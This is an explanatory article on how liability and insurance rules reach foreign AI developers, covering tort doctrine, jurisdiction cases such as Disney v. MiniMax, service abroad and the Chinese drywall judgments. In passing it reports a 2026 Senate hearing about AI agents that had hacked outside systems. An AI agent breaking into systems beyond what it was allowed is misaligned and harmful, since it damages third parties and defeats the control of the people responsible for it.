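# Reach of AI liability and mandatory insurance over foreign developers

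## What it takes to make a foreign AI developer pay

AI liability is the law that lets people harmed by an artificial intelligence (AI) system make someone else pay for the harm. Most of it belongs to tort law, the branch of private law that lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury, even if the two never had a contract. Some legislators in the United States and Europe want AI developers (the firms that train AI models) to pay more often than existing law makes them, and some proposals would also require developers to carry insurance. These rules depend on courts, which can do little to make a firm pay if it has no property or staff in their territory. People there can still download the firm's model, but a judgment against the firm can usually be enforced in another country only if that country's courts agree.

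A foreign developer is one based outside the jurisdiction where the harm occurs. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) gives two examples, both involving American firms. In the first, an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal, but the claim never went ahead. In the second, which is hypothetical, a Southeast Asian company builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's open-weight Llama models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without Meta. If the chatbot gives out wrong health information, the victim has a fairly clear claim against the local company, as the deployer, but it is unsettled whether Meta owes anything.

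### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

A developer is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and so causes an injury it could have foreseen. Judges and juries ask what a careful firm would have done. Breaking a safety statute or ignoring industry standards counts heavily against the defendant, as the legal publication Lawfare explains. Strict liability applies no matter how careful the defendant was. *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a Noema essay by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives the usual examples of people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger, who must pay for the injuries that follow. Weil wants courts to extend strict liability to the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody understands.

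Product liability applies to makers and sellers of defective goods. American courts made it strict in the mid-twentieth century because injured customers had trouble proving that manufacturers were negligent. It has since moved partway back toward negligence, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). Liability is still fully strict for manufacturing defects, where an individual item is made incorrectly. Plaintiffs who allege a design defect have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and those who allege a failure to warn have to show that the warnings were inadequate.

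*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Even under negligence law, a customer defrauded by a careless developer's AI sales agent may have no claim, because negligence covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

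The main reason to apply such old doctrines to a new technology is that nobody knows enough to write good rules in advance. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, note that a regulator has to name the precautions it wants, and for frontier AI best practice hardly exists yet. Liability, which they compare to a carbon price, lets the developer choose the precautions, scales with the harm, and postpones the hard decisions until the facts are known. They also warn that compulsory insurance cannot replace liability, because premiums stop tracking risk if the insured firm never has to pay for harm. They do not mention that a factory abroad does not pay a national carbon price, which makes the comparison awkward when the developer is foreign.

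Advocates of liability disagree about how strict it should be. Weil objects to negligence because a court would look for a precaution the developer failed to take, and there may be none if current science cannot predict or prevent the failure. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be negligent, just as a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone. Ramakrishnan also fears that strict liability would lead developers to withhold useful capabilities, because they would pay for every misuse but collect only part of the benefit. American courts tend to reserve strict liability, the rule they apply to dynamite, for uncommon activities, and building models with dangerous capabilities becomes harder to call uncommon as more developers in the United States and abroad become able to do it.

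Congress was still debating AI developers' liability in the autumn of 2026. At a Senate hearing on 30 September about AI agents that had hacked outside systems, the law professor Paul Ohm urged strict liability for developers. The chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, had a narrower plan that would hold developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A day later, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill. The following week, the Democratic representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

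Meanwhile, lawsuits have gone ahead under existing law. Stan (2026) reported in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that by June 2026 Florida had sued OpenAI, the chatbot company Character.AI had settled, and courts had refused to extend Section 230 to chatbots. That statute shields websites from liability for what their users post. The cases Ramakrishnan lists as the first large batch of tort suits over such models are against Character.AI's maker, OpenAI and xAI, all American firms sued in American courts.

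### From harm to payment

A victim must get through several steps to be paid for an injury. A court must have personal jurisdiction, the power to bind the defendant. How far that power extends to a foreign firm depends on the firm's ties to the court's location. Some rule, such as negligence, must make the defendant liable. The court must then give judgment, which it can do by default if the defendant never appears. Finally, the defendant must have assets the victim can collect from, such as bank accounts, equipment or money owed by local customers. If the assets are in another country, the victim must ask the courts there to recognize the judgment, meaning to give it effect, and they may refuse.

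As a formula:

expected payment = J × W × S × D

J is the chance that a court has jurisdiction, W is the chance that the victim then wins, S is the share of the judgment that the victim collects, and D is the damages. The example below uses a $100 million claim and invented numbers, only to show how the factors combine.

| Developer | J | W | S | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | $50 million |
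| Foreign, with a local subsidiary | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | $27 million |
| Foreign, selling online from abroad | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $3.5 million |
| Foreign, publishing open weights only | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | $0.45 million |

Because the factors are multiplied, one small factor is enough to keep the expected payment low. If jurisdiction over the online seller were certain (J = 1.0), the victim's expected payment would rise only from $3.5 million to $5 million. If instead the seller ignored the suit and the court almost always found against it by default (W = 0.9), the expected payment would be $6.3 million. Only a larger S makes a big difference, since the figure would be $35 million if the victim could collect in full. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would require foreign developers to designate an agent for service of process (someone in the United States who accepts lawsuits for them) before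 they make a system available there, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. This would make it easier to start a suit but would not by itself give the victim any assets to collect from.

The effect on care follows from the same arithmetic. Imagine a safeguard that lowers the chance of this $100 million accident by one percentage point. It is worth $1 million to the potential victims, $500,000 to the domestic developer and $35,000 to the online seller. If it costs $200,000, the domestic firm buys it and the foreign one does not. (This holds W fixed. Under negligence, buying the safeguard would also improve the firm's chances in court.)

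The formula leaves out the expense of suing abroad and the harm a lawsuit can do to a firm's reputation. Because of the expense, a lawyer may decline a case with an expected payment of $3.5 million, and the developer would then pay nothing. But a lawsuit can hurt a firm's reputation wherever it keeps its money, and Ramakrishnan cites studies that found this deters companies more than the sums they lose in court. Some of the damage comes from internal documents that plaintiffs uncover, though, and a defendant that doesn't appear in court may never hand any over.

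### Subsidiary, online seller, open weights

A foreign developer with a local subsidiary has an office, staff and bank accounts that a court can reach. But the subsidiary is a separate company, and the parent decides how much money to leave in it. To reach the parent's own money, the victim must show that the parent is itself liable or persuade the court to "pierce the corporate veil" and hold the parent, as shareholder, responsible for the subsidiary's wrongs. A parent that values its local business has a reason to pay even if no court makes it.

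A developer selling online from abroad has customers in the victim's country but perhaps nothing else there. The sales give a court some ground for jurisdiction and produce a little money that a creditor might seize before it leaves the country, for instance at a payment processor. Collecting any more depends on the developer's home courts recognizing the judgment.

The last case is a developer that only publishes open weights. It may have no local customers or revenue, and it cannot recall a model that others have copied. Its liability is also less certain. Ramakrishnan observes that product liability attaches to commercial sale or distribution and would therefore miss many open releases, though negligence could still cover them. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that generosity should be no defence and traces the idea of a special exemption for open source to a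 discredited doctrine that once protected charities from suit. Even without an exemption, the victim has to show that the original developer, rather than whoever modified or deployed the model, caused the harm. One company can fall under more than one of these descriptions if it sells access to some models and gives away others.

### No reachable assets, or too few

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay a judgment or if its money is somewhere the court cannot reach. The two conditions create different incentives. Shavell (1986) analysed the first in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is all they can lose. Ramakrishnan applies this to AI with the example of a developer worth less than $1 trillion. It can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion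 in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, an accident bankrupts the developer in both cases, so liability gives it no reason to forgo the extra profit. Ramakrishnan and Shavell both argue that a negligence rule works better here, because a careful firm can avoid liability and keep its assets.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish a defendant with too few assets from one whom the victim fails to bring to court. Too few assets cap the payment, while disappearance reduces the expected payment by a fixed proportion. A firm that escapes nine times in ten expects to pay a tenth of any harm, so it still has an incentive to prefer smaller accidents, but one only a tenth as strong as it should be. In their model, a negligence rule gives this firm the same incentives as strict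 liability if the law excuses careless parties from paying for accidents that would have happened even with due care.

A rich foreign developer can be in either position. If its home courts might not recognise the judgment, its expected payment shrinks in proportion to that risk. If victims are certain to collect from its local assets but can collect from nothing else, those assets cap its payment. A company with billions at home and $10 million in a local account would then pay at most $10 million, so S is 0.1 for a claim of $100 million and 0.01 for a claim of $1 billion.

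Punitive damages, the usual remedy when defendants often escape liability, make the occasional judgment larger, but a larger judgment doesn't help if there is nothing more to collect. A court would have to multiply damages about fourteen times to bring the online seller in the table up to the domestic firm's $50 million. If the court can reach only the $10 million account, the resulting $1.4 billion judgment still yields $10 million.

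### Who bears the cost if foreign firms escape

Hawley's fellow Republicans at the September hearing mostly stressed competition with China. "What we don't want to do is fall behind China," said Senator Joni Ernst. She was speaking about AI policy in general, but the concern applies to liability in a specific way.

Suppose a legislature replaces negligence with a stricter rule, and W rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The domestic developer's expected payment on the $100 million claim rises from $50 million to $80 million, and the online seller's rises from $3.5 million to $5.6 million. The gap between them widens from $46.5 million to $74.4 million. The domestic firm must recover the added cost through higher prices, or avoid it by spending more on safeguards and withholding risky features. The online seller has to do neither. On this view, customers then switch to the cheaper or less restricted model,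 since much of the harm falls on third parties. Accidents increasingly come from the developers with the least reason to prevent them, victims collect nothing, and the country has weakened the only firms its courts could control. A domestic developer might even move abroad. Domestic firms alone bear the cost of the law, and the public gets little safety for it. Whether buyers and producers behave this way is an empirical question, and older industries such as light aircraft provide some evidence.

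A domestic firm that never trained a model may also have to pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) says that Colorado's 2026 law apportions fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases. If a law of that type also limits each party to paying its own share, and an absent foreign developer carries 70% of the fault, the victim recovers 30% of the damages from the local deployer and loses the rest. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from the deployer, which then has to pursue the developer abroad at its own expense.

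Shavell's remedies for judgment-proof defendants include compulsory insurance and making other parties liable. Extending liability reduces risk to the degree that those parties have assets at stake and can control the injurer's conduct. A deployer is the nearest candidate, but under the AI LEAD Act it could seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A distributor, such as an app store, cloud marketplace or model repository, may have local assets where the developer has none, and it can refuse to carry a model. An insurer can pay in the developer's place if the law requires insurance for market entry and lets victims sue the insurer instead of the developer (a direct action).

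## Disney v. MiniMax and the power of American courts over a Chinese AI company

In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the Chinese AI company MiniMax in a federal court in California. They accused it of copying their films and characters in Hailuo AI, a service that turns text prompts into images and short videos. MiniMax, which has its headquarters in Shanghai, denied that an American court had any power over it. Someone suing a foreign AI company over an injury would first face the same objection. A judge rejected MiniMax's argument in May 2026, but his reasoning depended on copyright being federal law, and a person injured by a chatbot usually has a claim only under state law.

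### The companies behind Hailuo AI

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery promised in a joint statement to hold infringers accountable "wherever they may be based", according to IPWatchdog's *Disney and Others Allege Chinese AI Company's Copyright Infringement is 'Willful'* (2025). Their complaint, *Disney v. Minimax* (2025), names MiniMax itself and two other companies as defendants. The two are Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology (SXJT), based in Shanghai, and Nanonoble, based in Singapore. SXJT, which does business as MiniMax according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026), applied for the American trademark "MiniMax". Nanonoble applied for "Hailuo", appears in Apple's App Store as the app's developer, and receives the payments for subscriptions bought on the website. The group's listed company, which is incorporated in the Cayman Islands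 and traded in Hong Kong, is not a named defendant. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $116.6 million, almost four times the figure a year earlier, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

The studios based their case for jurisdiction on MiniMax's American customers and business ties, not on an American office. They pointed out that the Hailuo app was in the Apple and Google stores and that customers paid in dollars through Stripe, a San Francisco payment processor. Cloudflare, another San Francisco company, kept copies of Hailuo's videos on servers close to American viewers. MiniMax advertised on Instagram, held a meetup with a California company, and called its product "a Hollywood Studio in your pocket", which the studios took as a sign that it meant to compete with them. Hailuo's terms of service also provided for disputes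 to be heard in the courts of the United States or Singapore.

In April 2026 the defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case. The Chinese company argued that the court had no jurisdiction over it, while Nanonoble disputed whether copyright protects the characters, according to MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble move to dismiss studios' US copyright case* (2026). The Chinese company said that the American contacts belonged to Nanonoble, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026). HTC, the Taiwanese phone maker, had earlier made a similar argument to a Texas court, saying that its American subsidiary alone had imported its phones and decided where they went, according to Orrick's *Personal Jurisdiction/Forum Non Conveniens* (2019). If the argument works, a developer can sell abroad through a thinly funded affiliate and keep its own assets out of the lawsuit.

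Judge Stanley Blumenfeld denied both motions on 22 May. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*, he held that the application to register MINIMAX as an American trademark made a prima facie case for jurisdiction, which means the studios had shown enough to continue. He also wrote that there was "competing evidence", as quoted in MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026), and at this stage a judge has to resolve such conflicts in the plaintiff's favour. SXJT can therefore dispute jurisdiction again once there is a fuller record. Kastner, Baxter and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI Back in Court* that by late June the parties were heading for discovery, in which each side has to hand over documents.

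### How much contact a court needs

The US Constitution bars courts from taking anyone's property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court treats this as a limit on whom a court can bind. Since *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945), a defendant from elsewhere must have enough contact with the court's territory ("minimum contacts") to make it fair to sue the defendant there. A plaintiff can sue a company over any claim in the state where the company is incorporated or has its headquarters. In other states, the plaintiff must connect the claim to something the company did there.

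To make that connection, a plaintiff must show that the company deliberately directed its activity at the forum and that the claim arises from or relates to that activity. The company can still avoid jurisdiction by showing that it would be unreasonable, for example because defending the case there would be extremely burdensome. Lawyers call the first requirement purposeful direction when the wrong took place outside the forum. To decide whether it is met, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, asks whether the defendant acted intentionally, aimed the act expressly at the forum and knew that harm was likely there. Most disputes about foreign websites are over whether the defendant aimed its act at the forum.

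The Supreme Court's hardest case for an injured person to overcome is *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011). Robert Nicastro lost four fingers at work in New Jersey to a metal-shearing machine made in England. J. McIntyre, the manufacturer, sold its machines through an independent distributor in Ohio, which had since gone bankrupt. J. McIntyre wanted sales anywhere in the United States and sent people to American trade shows, but never to one in New Jersey, where at most four of its machines ended up. The Court held, six to three, that New Jersey's courts had no jurisdiction. Four of the six justices reasoned that the manufacturer had targeted the United States but not New Jersey. The other two, in an opinion by Justice Stephen Breyer, thought there were too few sales for jurisdiction under existing precedent and declined to go further. Breyer worried about how a stricter or looser rule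 would affect companies that sell to the whole world from a website or through an intermediary such as Amazon.

The Ninth Circuit took a fairly broad view of jurisdiction over websites in *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025). Brandon Briskin, a Californian, had used his phone to buy sports clothes from a shop whose payments were processed by Shopify, a Canadian company. He alleged that Shopify put tracking software on the phone and used his data to build a profile of him. Shopify replied that it treats California like everywhere else and so could not have aimed at it. Ten of the eleven judges rejected this, holding that a company can aim at California without preferring it. Shopify knew the phone was in California when it interacted with it, and such interactions were a regular part of its business. The dissenting judge objected that jurisdiction would now follow a device wherever its owner took it.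 The decision matters for chatbots because Briskin sued under state law and chatbot developers also deal directly with each user's device, but it binds only the federal courts of the western states.

### Adding up contacts across the country

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 4(k)(2), adopted in 1993, lets a federal court count a defendant's contacts with the whole United States. It applies when the claim arises under federal law, no state's courts have jurisdiction over the defendant, and jurisdiction is consistent with the Constitution. For example, a foreign developer might have 150 American customers, three in each state, who pay for a service that infringes copyrights. Three customers might be too few to give any one state's courts jurisdiction, so without the rule, the developer could infringe copyrights across the country without being answerable in any American court. Under Rule 4(k)(2),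 a federal court can consider all 150 customers together.

A defendant can avoid the rule by naming a state where the plaintiff could sue it instead, but then the plaintiff can sue there. The rule doesn't reach American companies because they always have a home state where they can be sued. Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company, Inc. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025) describes how, when the publisher Dow Jones sued the AI search company Perplexity in New York, the two sides argued about Perplexity's ties to that state, such as its plans to hire there and its advertising in Times Square. Even if Perplexity won on jurisdiction, it could expect to defend itself in another American court, whereas MiniMax might not have to defend itself in any American court if it won.

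The closest precedent to the studios' case is *Lang Van v. VNG* (2022). VNG, a Vietnamese company, ran a music service available worldwide, and Lang Van, a Californian producer of Vietnamese music, sued it for copyright infringement. The trial court twice dismissed the suit for lack of ties to California. *Ninth Circuit Recognizes 'Catch All' Jurisdiction Over Foreign-Based Internet IP Infringers* explains that the trial court never considered Rule 4(k)(2). The Ninth Circuit reversed under that rule, looking at VNG's contacts with the country as a whole, including the music app it offered to Americans.

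The same year, the court decided a case about ThisAV, a foreign video site with most of its audience outside the United States. The trial judge had found that the owners did not expressly aim their content at the United States, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Will Co. Ltd. v. Lee* (2022). The appeals court disagreed, partly because the owners had put the site on servers in Utah and paid a delivery network to make it load faster in North America. This explains why the studios' complaint includes a long paragraph on MiniMax's use of Cloudflare. Before these two decisions, a foreign app developer had a better chance of avoiding American jurisdiction. In *Voodoo SAS v. SayGames LLC*, a French game maker sued a Belarusian one for copyright infringement in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Neither company had an American office, and the judge dismissed the case for lack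 of jurisdiction.

Blumenfeld relied on a trademark application, although there was much evidence of American sales. Relying on sales would have revived the argument that Nanonoble was the seller. SXJT itself had filed the application with the American government, declaring that it intended to use the name for AI services in the United States.

Other courts had already treated trademark filings as contacts with the whole country. In June 2025, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, found jurisdiction over a foreign holding company that had obtained more than 60 American trademark registrations, according to IP Update's *Jurisdiction Affirmed*. In *Expensify Inc. v. Swappoint AG et al* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss a case against foreign defendants who had both a registration and an app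 on sale in the United States.

This is weak evidence of what will happen to other AI developers. The trademark application would be directly relevant to a trademark dispute, but the studios sued over copied characters, so it mattered mainly as evidence that SXJT was behind the American service. SXJT can still try to disprove that. Blumenfeld's ruling does not bind other judges, and a developer who reads it can leave its trademarks unregistered or register them in the name of the affiliate that makes the sales, and would lose little by doing so.

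### What Congress may authorise

*Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025) suggests that Congress could extend the jurisdiction of American courts further. American victims of terrorist attacks in Israel and the West Bank had sued the PLO and the Palestinian Authority under a federal antiterrorism law, but in 2016 an appeals court threw out their $655.5 million judgment for lack of jurisdiction. Congress responded in 2019 with a law that treated the two organisations as consenting to suit if they kept up certain activities in the United States or paid people who had killed or injured Americans, or those people's families. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent.

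The Court concluded that the Fifth Amendment, which restrains the federal government, does not import the minimum-contacts test that the Fourteenth Amendment applies to the states. One purpose of that test is to stop each state from intruding on the others, a concern that does not arise for the federal government, which also has power over foreign affairs. The Court declined to say what limits the Fifth Amendment does set, and it stressed that the 2019 law was narrow, covering two named organisations and conduct closely tied to American foreign policy. A law covering every foreign AI developer with an American victim would test those limits. Restricting the law to developers who knowingly serve American users would be much safer, and Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion in *Nicastro* had already raised the possibility of Congress acting in cases of that type.

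Congress has not passed such a law for AI, and Rule 4(k)(2) is a general rule of procedure. Blumenfeld ruled eleven months after *Fuld* and still looked for minimum contacts with the United States.

### A user injured by a foreign chatbot

MiniMax also runs Talkie, a chatbot that competes with Character.AI in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Sue Chinese AI Startup MiniMax* (2025). Suppose a man in Texas follows Talkie's medical advice, ends up in hospital and sues MiniMax for negligence. Negligence is a state-law claim, so Rule 4(k)(2) does not apply, even if he files in federal court. The federal court would have jurisdiction over MiniMax only if a Texas court would, and the company's customers in the other 49 states would not count toward it. MiniMax's trademark application helps him very little because nothing in it is about Texas.

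He may still win on jurisdiction. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court let accident victims sue Ford in the states where they lived and crashed because Ford sold and serviced the same models there, even though it had first sold their cars elsewhere. If MiniMax has paying subscribers in Texas and its service injures one of them there, the connection is at least as close. Nicastro's difficulty was that somebody else had brought the machine to New Jersey, whereas MiniMax would have delivered the advice itself. But the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, has been less willing than the Ninth to find jurisdiction over online defendants. In *Johnson v. TheHuffingtonPost.com* (2021), a libel case, it held that a website does not target Texas merely because Texans can visit it. A free chatbot with no Texan subscribers looks more like that website,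 so courts might hear a Californian's suit but dismiss a Texan's over the same injury.

Hailuo's terms of service suggest that consent could also give American courts jurisdiction. A company that agrees in advance to a court's jurisdiction cannot object to it later, whatever its contacts with the forum, so a user who accepted similar terms for Talkie could hold MiniMax to them. But a developer can rewrite its terms to name only its home courts or to require private arbitration. And someone who never used the chatbot, such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot that runs on the developer's model, has no terms to rely on.

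The Texan's lawyer would also look for a federal claim to add to the suit, perhaps over how the app collected his data. Many federal courts that have jurisdiction over a defendant for one claim will also hear a state-law claim based on the same facts, but bad medical advice has little to do with data collection. Congress could solve this problem by creating a federal cause of action for AI harm, as the AI LEAD Act would.

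None of this effort is necessary against an American developer. The Texan could sue OpenAI for negligence in California, where it is headquartered, without proving anything about its business in Texas. So J, the chance that a court has jurisdiction, is lower for the foreign developer, which gives it an advantage even before anyone tries to collect. That advantage is larger in a negligence case than in a copyright case.

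### Subscriptions, resellers and open weights

A foreign developer that sells subscriptions to Americans is the easiest kind for American courts to reach, because it knows where its customers are, takes their money and could block them. Most of the studios' evidence against MiniMax is of such sales, and SXJT would have had little basis to contest jurisdiction if it had sold the subscriptions in its own name. For an injury claim under state law, the subscriber's own payments and conversations do much to establish jurisdiction, especially on the West Coast after *Briskin*.

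A developer might sell nothing to the public and instead license its model to an American cloud company that offers it to businesses nationwide. For a federal claim, the licence is a deliberate contact with the United States. For a negligence claim in New Jersey, the developer can argue, as J. McIntyre did, that it let the distributor decide where to sell. Much would depend on who runs the model. If the cloud company keeps a copy on its own servers, the developer may never learn that New Jersey was involved. If the developer's servers answer each question, the developer deals with the user almost as directly as Shopify did with Briskin. Orrick's *Intellectual Property* (2019) also reports that a Nevada court counted a German company's use of an American affiliate as its distributor in favour of jurisdiction. The victim can also sue the reseller, which is often the better option.

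A developer that only posts open weights has the best defence. Suppose a Chinese laboratory uploads a model to Hugging Face, an American repository, and a firm in Ohio downloads it and builds a chatbot that injures someone. The laboratory has no customer in Ohio and gets no money from the download. A plaintiff would compare its use of Hugging Face with ThisAV's use of servers in Utah, but ThisAV's owners paid for faster service to American viewers, while the laboratory used the repository that developers everywhere use. *Briskin* wouldn't help the plaintiff much either, because the laboratory has no contact with the chatbot's users and cannot tell where they are. A negligence suit in Ohio against the laboratory would probably fail for lack of jurisdiction. A federal claim would have a better chance if the laboratory also promoted the model to American businesses or sold them access to a hosted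 version. Even then, a plaintiff injured through the free copy would have to show that the injury relates to the promotion or the paid service.

### Serving papers in Shanghai

Before a court can bind a defendant, the plaintiff has to serve it by formally delivering the summons and complaint. The studios sued in September 2025 but had not served any defendant by December. On 19 December, Judge Blumenfeld threatened to dismiss the case because more than 90 days had passed, and warned that he would treat a failure to respond as consent to dismissal. *Judge Blumenfeld orders Disney to show cause why its case v. Minimax* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reproduces the order. The studios answered that the 90-day limit does not apply to defendants abroad. *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit* (Levy, 2025) reports that specialists the studios had hired in China and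 Singapore told them service could take eight to 24 months.

Service in China takes so long because China and the United States both belong to the 1965 Hague Service Convention. The plaintiff has the papers translated into Chinese and sends them to China's Ministry of Justice. The ministry checks them and passes them down through the court system to a local court, which delivers them and returns a certificate. China can refuse if it thinks delivery would harm its sovereignty or security. The treaty also permits service by post, except in countries that have objected, as China has.

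Email would be quicker, and American plaintiffs have often asked to use it to serve online sellers in China. The federal rules let a judge approve any method of service that no international agreement prohibits. Some judges have approved email because the Convention does not mention it. Others reply that the Convention allows only the methods it lists, and that China's objection to service by mail would mean little if plaintiffs could email the same papers. A federal judge in New York took the second view in *Smart Study v. Acuteye-US* (2022) and refused to enter a default judgment against Chinese sellers served by email. The Convention does not apply if the defendant's address is unknown, but this exception does not help a plaintiff suing a developer with a well-known headquarters.

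A plaintiff can sometimes serve a foreign company without sending papers abroad. In *Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed the family of two people killed in a car crash to serve the German manufacturer through its American subsidiary, because Illinois law treated the subsidiary as the parent's agent for receiving court papers. A plaintiff can't use this route against a foreign developer with no American subsidiary. Foreign applicants for American trademarks can name a US resident to receive legal papers, and *Can Trademark Applications and Administrative Proceedings Subject a Foreign Applicant to Service* (Bliss, 2023) explains that in the Ninth Circuit these can include papers for lawsuits. The trademark statute covers only proceedings that affect the mark, so it excludes copyright and injury claims.

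MiniMax ended the delay in early March 2026, when its American lawyers, from Quinn Emanuel, agreed to accept the complaint on behalf of the defendants in return for time until 24 April to respond, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Disney v. Minimax case marches on as Disney served Quinn Emanuel attorneys* (2026). The company gave up little, since a defendant that waives formal service can still contest jurisdiction, as SXJT did a month later. Ignoring the lawsuit would also have been awkward for a growing business with American customers and, by then, public shareholders.

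A developer with less to lose could wait for the ministry to serve the papers. Under the Convention, an American judge can enter a default judgment once six months have passed since the plaintiff sent the papers through an approved channel, if no certificate has come back despite every reasonable effort to get one. A plaintiff who serves by email may get a default judgment faster but risks being unable to collect. Defective service is a standard reason for foreign courts to refuse to recognize a judgment, and the developer's money may all be in China.

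## Chinese drywall, Clearview AI and collecting from a firm based abroad

In 2010 a group of Virginia homeowners won an American default judgment against Taishan Gypsum, a Chinese drywall manufacturer. Taishan had few or no assets in the United States and did not pay until 2015. It settled with thousands of other homeowners in 2019. European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, roughly €96 million since 2022, and there is no public record of it paying any of this.

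### Taishan ignores the lawsuits

Hurricanes and a housing boom left American builders short of drywall, and between 2005 and 2008 contractors installed hundreds of millions of square feet of Chinese drywall. Some of it gave off a foul-smelling gas that corroded copper wiring and ruined appliances. Homeowners sued companies throughout the supply chain, and in 2009 a judicial panel sent the federal cases to Judge Eldon Fallon in New Orleans.

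Taishan received its first complaint through the Hague Service Convention in May 2009. Three days later it prepared a report for the leaders of CNBM Group, the state-owned company at the top of its corporate family, according to a jurisdiction ruling by Fallon's court, the Eastern District of Louisiana (2017). In the report, Taishan acknowledged that more than 70 million square feet of its drywall had gone to the United States, said it was "not inclined to respond to the lawsuit" and asked whether its superiors agreed.

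Taishan did not appear in court, and in May 2010 Fallon entered a default judgment of $2.6 million for the owners of seven homes. Although the case was undefended, Fallon had required evidence of the damage, and the plaintiffs spent about $1 million presenting it, according to the transcript of a later hearing in *In re Chinese-Manufactured Drywall* (Eastern District of Louisiana, 2015).

On the last day for an appeal, Taishan hired lawyers and argued that the court had no jurisdiction over it, a dispute that took four years. Lawyers flew to Hong Kong in April 2011 to question Taishan's witnesses, but the three interpreters argued with each other for pages of the transcript. Fallon ordered a second round of questioning and went to Hong Kong himself in January 2012, where he spent five days ruling on objections.

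He upheld jurisdiction that September, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana and Texas, affirmed in January 2014. Elrod's opinion for the court, *In re Chinese-Manufactured Drywall* (2014), relies on Taishan's direct dealings with a Virginia distributor. Taishan had twice sold the distributor 100,000 sheets and had printed its Virginia telephone number on the edging tape. By contrast, J. McIntyre, the English manufacturer that was held to be outside New Jersey's jurisdiction, had sold through an independent distributor in another state. The Fifth Circuit ruled against Taishan in three more cases in May.

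After Taishan lost its challenge to jurisdiction, its senior managers decided to stop taking part in the litigation. They dismissed the company's American lawyers, and Taishan did not appear at a July 2014 hearing where it was supposed to disclose its assets.

### What made Taishan return

Fallon held Taishan in contempt. He ordered it to pay a $40,000 penalty and $15,000 towards the plaintiffs' legal fees, trivial sums for a company with annual revenue of more than 5 billion yuan. He also barred Taishan and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until Taishan took part in the case, and any company that broke the ban would forfeit 25% of that year's profits. USC's *Exchange Database*, a record of US-China dealings, notes that he had the order sent to the commerce secretary, the attorney general and the chair of a Senate committee.

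The ban did Taishan little harm because it sold most of its drywall in China, but its affiliates had more to lose. One had an American office and described itself as an important supplier of building materials in the United States. To find such business, the plaintiffs' lawyers examined shipments to large retailers, hoping to seize cargo, and found affiliates involved in a dispute in Oregon and in the timber trade. In April 2015 Fallon ordered Wal-Mart to give evidence about its dealings with the group, according to Law360's *In Re Chinese-Manufactured Drywall*, a series of news summaries.

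Taishan reappeared in February 2015. At a hearing on 17 March, its new lawyer told Fallon that it had stayed away out of fear, because it did not understand American courts. Fallon did not accept this from a company that had employed, in his words, "a very fine firm". His order that day, *In re Chinese-Manufactured Drywall* (2015), gave Taishan until 31 March to pay the original judgment with interest and costs. In early April Taishan announced that it had paid $2.7 million to the seven families, who had waited almost five years. It argued that the plaintiffs therefore no longer had any right to search for its American assets.

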